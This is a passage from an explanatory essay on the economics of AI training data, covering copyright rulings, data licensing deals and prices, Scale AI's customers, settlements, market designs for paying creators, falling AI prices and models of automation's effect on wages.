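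ROSS's system generated no text of its own, and the judges stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI. Lawyers nevertheless expect the parties in other AI lawsuits to test how widely the ruling's reasoning applies, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the *merger* doctrine, under which copyright doesn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The economic worry is that protecting a close paraphrase of a court ruling could give a publisher control over the legal point itself. The Third Circuit's ruling covers only part of the lawsuit, and ROSS could still ask the Supreme Court to review it.

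### Why a model's answers have less protection

The reasoning in *Ross* looks useful to an AI laboratory whose rival distils its model, since the rival is building a direct substitute, but Thomson Reuters won because people had written the headnotes. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright covers an AI system's output only where a human decided enough of its expression, and that writing a prompt isn't normally enough. Copyright therefore probably doesn't protect an answer that Claude or ChatGPT writes to a short question.

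Even where a model's answer qualifies for copyright, the laboratory is unlikely to own it. In 2023 a Beijing court ruled that an AI-generated picture could be copyrighted and that the copyright belonged to the user who had refined the prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it, because businesses want to own the text and code they pay for. Copyright also protects wording, not ideas or skills, so a rival's model that has learned how to fix a certain kind of bug and then writes its own code may have copied nothing the law covers.

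The laboratories also have a reason not to push too hard for stronger rights. They defend their own training on books and websites as fair use, and the broader that exception is, the more it protects rivals who distill their models.

The laboratories can still rely on contracts, since their terms of service forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model. In February, Anthropic complained that the three firms had broken its terms and its regional restrictions. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so if a customer posts answers online and a different company trains on them, the terms don't bind that company. It may not even know where the text came from, which is roughly what DeepSeek said about V3.

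### What Scale AI's customers did

A supplier that works for several laboratories can also carry value from one to another. Scale AI's customers faced this risk in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale organised data labelling for most of the leading AI companies. Within days Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to leave and that Microsoft and xAI were pulling back. Google was Scale's largest customer and had expected to spend about $200 million there that year. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, but said it had begun winding down months before the deal.

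The laboratories feared losing labelled examples and also revealing their models' weaknesses through their orders. If Google ordered 50,000 worked problems in organic chemistry, Scale would know that Google's model was weak in that subject and what its researchers thought would fix it. Meta could learn from that without receiving any of the records. Scale said that it would protect its customers' data.

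Google's reaction shows only that it valued secrecy at no less than the extra cost of using another supplier, not at the full $200 million. If the replacement cost 5 per cent more, that would be $10 million a year. Several other labelling companies were ready to take the work, so the extra cost was probably low.

The laboratories had willingly shared Scale with their rivals for years while no rival owned it. Scale had protected their secrets imperfectly in that time, and *Business Insider* found that month that it kept confidential client instructions in online documents that anybody with the link could open. The laboratories' behaviour suggests that they could tolerate some leakage between customers but objected to one competitor being able to collect it all.

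Scale laid off about 14 per cent of its staff in July, which it blamed on expanding too fast. Its former customers moved their work to competitors such as Turing, which advertised its neutrality.

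## Deals, prices and content supply: who gains from AI training

AI laboratories pay suppliers such as Scale AI for help with training data, but most people whose web pages, pictures and code developers had already used to train AI models received nothing. Training benefits data producers, AI developers and the developers' customers, but it can hurt workers whose tasks the models learn. How much each group gains or loses depends largely on whether it can withhold something the others need.

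### Who gets paid for training data

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 publicly reported data deals from 2016 to 2025. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only 16 of the 73 have a public price. Those prices total $677.3 million, including $250 million for a five-year deal between OpenAI and News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*.

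AI developers usually pay a fixed sum to a company that holds the content, and the sum doesn't rise if the resulting model earns more. Only six of the deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the content. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and passed none of the money on to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

Jia and colleagues conclude that creators' royalties round to zero. The figures can't quite establish that, because five of the six revenue-sharing deals don't disclose an amount and the sixth gives only a rate of $2,500 a book. The total is also rough, because it adds five years of payments to News Corp to one year of Google's payments to Reddit. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits, and several others may never have become deals. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the list leans towards large, American and English-language deals. The list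 is good evidence that intermediaries receive most of the disclosed money, but not of the total amount paid.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found a similar pattern in 24 transactions from 2020 to 2025, seven of which paid the original creators. Their list includes purchases of whole companies, so the ratio is only a rough guide, and the prices they collected are more informative.

| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Who receives it |
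|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | Author and publisher, half each |
| Unpublished video | $1 to $4 a minute | The video's creator |
| Independent music | €0.30 to €2.00 a track | Musicians |
| Freepik's stock images | 2 to 4 cents an image | Freepik |
| Reddit's posts | About $60 million a year | Reddit |
| News Corp's archive | Over $250 million in five years | News Corp |

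Creators get paid when they still control something the buyer wants. A person with unpublished video can refuse to sell it. Reddit's users gave the company broad rights to their posts when they accepted its terms of service, so they can't withhold those posts from a buyer. Creators are in the strongest position when the material doesn't exist yet. Mercor, whose experts write new material, had annualized revenue of $450 million in 2025.

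Organising can also help. Journalists at *Le Monde* used their union to win a quarter of the revenue from the newspaper's AI deals. For many creators, though, the sums would be small even with a fair split. At Freepik's prices, a photographer with 1,000 images would receive between $20 and $40 if the company passed on all the money.

### Settlements

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books is more than twice the total of the prices Jia and colleagues found. It comes to about $3,000 a book, but it doesn't pay for training. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, explain that the court had ruled that training was fair use for books Anthropic bought, but not for books it downloaded from pirate sites. Under that ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book owes the author nothing beyond the ordinary price.

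Another court reached a different result on similar facts, holding that Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models was fair use. But it added that the authors might have won with better evidence. Writers and developers can't easily tell in advance who has to pay whom, so it is hard for them to agree on a price.

Privacy claims have also produced larger sums than licensing. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion in Texas over its use of biometric data, and $725 million over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that obtained Facebook users' data for political campaigns. These payments compensate for past misuse and don't give anyone a reason to produce more data.

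### Why a non-exclusive licence leaves the spillover in place

The usual non-exclusive licence makes good use of nonrival data, but it covers only the buyer's own use, not any benefit a rival gets by another route.

Suppose a newspaper spends $30 million a year on investigations, and training on the articles would improve two laboratories' models, which is worth $20 million to each laboratory. The investigations are worth doing, and the newspaper could pay for them by selling each laboratory a licence for $16 million. But if the second laboratory can lawfully copy the articles from the web, or distil the first laboratory's model, it won't buy a licence. The newspaper then gets at most $20 million and cuts the investigations, and both models lose the improvement.

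The problem is milder but remains if the second laboratory does have to buy. Another copy costs the newspaper almost nothing to supply, so it might accept $5 million. It would then collect at most $25 million, still less than the investigations cost. The first laboratory would be paying most of that for content that improves its competitor's model, and each laboratory would prefer that the other pay to keep the newspaper in business.

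Exclusive licences sell for more, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite the News Corp deal as an example. Exclusivity keeps other developers from licensing the data, but it doesn't stop them from distilling the buyer's model. News Corp also took part of its payment in credits for OpenAI's software. Such credits make a publisher more dependent on one developer as it builds that software into its own systems.

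### Are producers withdrawing?

If creators expect little in return, they may publish less. The clearest fall has been at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) cites research by del Rio-Chanona and others, who found that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had little access to ChatGPT.

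Programmers presumably stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow because ChatGPT could answer at once, not to protest against unpaid training. Many of the lost questions would already have had answers on the site. The loss is more serious for new problems, because when a programmer solves one with ChatGPT, the record goes into OpenAI's private collection, whereas an answer on Stack Overflow was available to every AI developer and every reader.

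Website owners have also restricted AI crawlers' access to what they publish. An audit by Longpre and others, cited by Jia and colleagues, examined C4, a large collection of web text widely used for training. Within a year, new restrictions on AI crawlers covered about 5 per cent of the text and 28 per cent of the text from the most important and actively maintained sites. Most of these restrictions are requests, which a crawler can ignore. The restrictions are not evidence that people are writing less, and a site that blocks crawlers may be preparing to sell a licence.

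Theory predicts that people will create less if developers train on their work without paying, but neither study measures this effect. It would be especially hard to isolate in news, because newspapers were losing advertising and staff long before chatbots. The evidence that less data is openly available is much stronger than the evidence that people are creating less of it.

### Free use, property rights or an intermediary

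Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani compare three ways to organise the market. In their model, many creators answer the same question imperfectly, and one AI firm combines their answers. Each creator can make her answer more accurate by working harder. The more closely the creators' errors are correlated, the less each additional answer is worth.

If the firm can use everything for free, creators earn nothing and produce nothing. This extreme result depends on the AI firm being the creators' only possible customer. A newspaper with subscribers would keep publishing, though perhaps less. The three researchers plan to add direct sales to the model.

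Strict property rights also fail. Even if creators own their work and can negotiate at no cost, the combined answer is exactly half as precise as a planner would make it. For example, suppose a unit of precision is worth $100 to the AI firm, and producing *k* units costs a creator $5*k*², so each additional unit costs more than the last. A planner would have her produce ten units. The firm has to pay the same price for every unit, so it holds the price down to $50, and she produces five.

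Now suppose other creators' work is so similar that each unit of hers adds only $40. The planner would want four units, while the firm offers $20 per unit and gets two. The correlation cuts her pay and effort, but she still produces half of what the planner would choose, as she did when her work was unrelated to others'. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani attribute the shortfall to both the correlation and the firm's market power, but in this example the firm's power as the only buyer explains all of it. If so, competition between developers for content may help creators more than stronger copyright would.

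In a second version of the model, creators follow conventional opinion to different degrees. Those who follow it closely produce almost as much as the planner would want, because the planner would want little from them. The most original creators produce only about half of what the planner would want, because the planner would want a great deal from them.

The proposed remedy is an intermediary like the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) supports a similar approach. It argues that competition drives the price of easily copied information towards zero, so the firms that gather and process it capture most of its value. In the version by Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, the intermediary sets a minimum price and charges AI firms a high fixed fee for access but little for each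 use. The low charge encourages firms to use data that costs nothing to copy, and the fixed fee pays for creating it. Some of the money goes to creators whose work is unusual.

They describe this design as tentative. It assumes that the intermediary knows every creator's costs and can measure originality. If creators ran it by majority vote, the majority might abolish the bonus for unusual work. An intermediary that sets prices for competing sellers can also resemble a cartel, which is why the largest American songwriters' societies operate under court decrees.

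Jia and colleagues propose a marketplace that would train small models on samples of each dataset and price the dataset by the estimated improvement. This would let small producers show that their data is useful. They accept that data with many close substitutes might still sell for very little, and they haven't built the marketplace.

### When AI output becomes training data

AI users can also reduce the value of the shared supply through what they publish. *Generative AI and Data Quality* describes an economy where each business chooses between human labour and AI. The AI performs well because it learns from everything businesses have done before, but its output mostly repeats old patterns and adds little new information. People know less about the past but experiment more. A business that switches to AI ignores the effect on the data that future AI will learn from, which is another data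 externality.

The model's main estimate is that AI output contains only 8 per cent as much new information as human output. In a simulation, a sharp fall in the cost of AI leads every business to adopt it. The quality of the data then declines, and people take back about 30 per cent of production. If AI firms compete, a tax on AI use corrects the problem. A monopolist charges so much, partly to protect its own future data, that businesses use too little AI, so the best policy in that case is a subsidy.

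The 8 per cent figure comes from experiments, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which researchers repeatedly trained models on AI output. Developers now commonly select the output first, for example by keeping only solutions that a computer has checked, and DeepSeek's R1 shows how much a model can learn that way. The economic model includes a scenario in which AI data is better than human data and more of it helps. It is named after AlphaGo, the program that learned the board game Go and then improved by playing against itself. Mathematics and programming are probably closer to that scenario, while news reporting, where somebody has to find out what happened, is probably closer to the pessimistic one.

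### How long developers keep their advantage

A developer can charge well above its costs only while customers can't get the same thing elsewhere. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans 2024) separates three markets: training data, the input data that a model needs for each prediction, and the predictions themselves. Sharing input data, such as today's sales figures, affects how strongly existing firms compete but not which firms exist, while training data can determine whether a new firm enters. Gans concludes that whether market power emerges and lasts depends mainly on whether firms can trade data with one another. Owners hesitate to sell training data because they fear being displaced, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

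How well this trade works is disputed. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that open collections and thriving commercial markets already give new developers the data they need. Many publishers sell to several buyers, which offers some support for this view. Data may also cost a newcomer less than computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is about 15 times the disclosed total for all the data deals, so a newcomer that could afford the computing could probably afford the licences. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) lists computing power and skilled staff, as well as data, among the inputs that may concentrate the market.

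Falling prices suggest that a developer's advantage at any given level of ability doesn't last long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for OpenAI's o3 model to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, the same company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

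Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. They caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for real work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year and cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test.

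A lower price doesn't necessarily reduce the share of each sale that the developer keeps as profit, because its costs fall too. Suppose a task sells for 10 cents and costs the developer 5 cents to run, and a year later both figures have fallen 13-fold. The developer still keeps half the price, but that is now less than 0.4 cents, so it must sell 13 times as many tasks to make the same profit. A customer who would have paid the old price saves more than 9 cents a task. Customers therefore get most of the gain from a given ability within a year or two, while developers make their money from abilities that are still new and from growth in use.

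Open models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. The best ones that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so a developer that stops improving its models soon loses its advantage. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat is smaller than it looks, because the leading developers' newest models are also cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Both can be right, because a leading developer can keep its customers as long as it keeps paying for better models.

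Developers' revenue is still very large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at roughly $14 million per employee at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. But with computing bills as large as Anthropic's, much of that money goes to the companies that supply chips and data centres.

### Workers whose tasks the models learn

Workers are also customers, so cheaper AI raises what their wages can buy, but it can also lower those wages. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, by Athey and Scott Morton, presents a model in which firms that adopt AI cut their costs and displace some of their workers, who push down pay in the jobs they move to. If an AI developer charges only slightly less than the cost of the labour it replaces, firms save little and have little to pass on to customers, while the displaced workers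 still lose.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model how labour "trains its own replacement". In their model, carrying out a task produces data that makes machines better at it, and firms switch the task to machines when that becomes cheaper than paying people. A call centre that records its agents, for example, is collecting material to train a system that could do their job.

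The analysis begins with an economy without spillovers, in which data about a task helps only with that task. The outcome then depends on σ, which measures how easily one task's output can substitute for another's, and η, which measures how strongly extra data raises machines' productivity. The dividing line is σ = 1/η, or σ = 2 if η is one half.

| | Tasks substitute poorly (σ below 1/η) | Tasks substitute easily (σ above 1/η) |
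|---|---|---|
| Long-run automation | Essentially all tasks | Can stop at some tasks |
| Long-run wages | Rise, then level off | Keep rising |
| Early on, a planner would move machines | Towards tasks with little data | Away from tasks with little data |

In this model, workers eventually lose their high pay when tasks substitute poorly for one another. The tasks that machines can't do limit output, so they pay well at first, which is why economists usually expect workers to benefit. But the economy needs a lot of these tasks, so people do a lot of them, and the resulting data eventually lets machines take over. When tasks substitute easily, the economy instead does more of what machines already do well. The other tasks generate little data, so machines stay bad at them and workers keep them.

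Spillovers remove the workers' advantage in the second case. Data from insurance calls may improve a system that handles bank calls, and that system may produce data that helps with sales calls. If chains like this link every task to every other, the economy automates essentially all tasks in the long run, regardless of how easily one task can substitute for another or how little data some tasks start with. Farboodi, Koh and Xia find that wages level off whenever automation is complete in the long run, so with these links wages level off in both cases.

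They also find that the direction of data collection is generally inefficient, because a firm choosing which tasks to automate ignores what the data will be worth to others later. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the planner would put more machines to work early on tasks with little data, since those tasks hold back the rest. When tasks are close substitutes, the planner would concentrate even more on tasks with plenty of data. The planner maximizes total output, so correcting the inefficiency may not help workers. When tasks are poor substitutes, it could mean that the tasks that still pay workers well are automated sooner.

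If the stock of machines stayed fixed, complete automation would take a long time, because the share of tasks that people do would shrink as a power of time. If it fell inversely with the square root of time, for example, each halving of the share would take four times as long as the one before. Machines would be able to do many of the remaining tasks, but people would still be cheaper. Some sectors could automate quickly while the rest of the economy hardly changed, because little of their data would be useful elsewhere. If firms can keep adding machines, growth becomes explosive, but wages still stagnate in the long run.

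The model has only one kind of worker and no unemployment, so it can't show which people lose. It also assumes that firms share a pool of data. In practice, a firm that records its employees usually keeps the recordings, which would slow the spread of automation between firms. Workers in the model earn a wage for the task but nothing for the data.

Some accountants write training examples through Mercor for an hourly fee. An accountant who refuses does little to protect her job, because another accountant's examples would teach a model much the same things. The fee pays the accountants who write the examples for their time, but those who never wrote any may earn less as a result.
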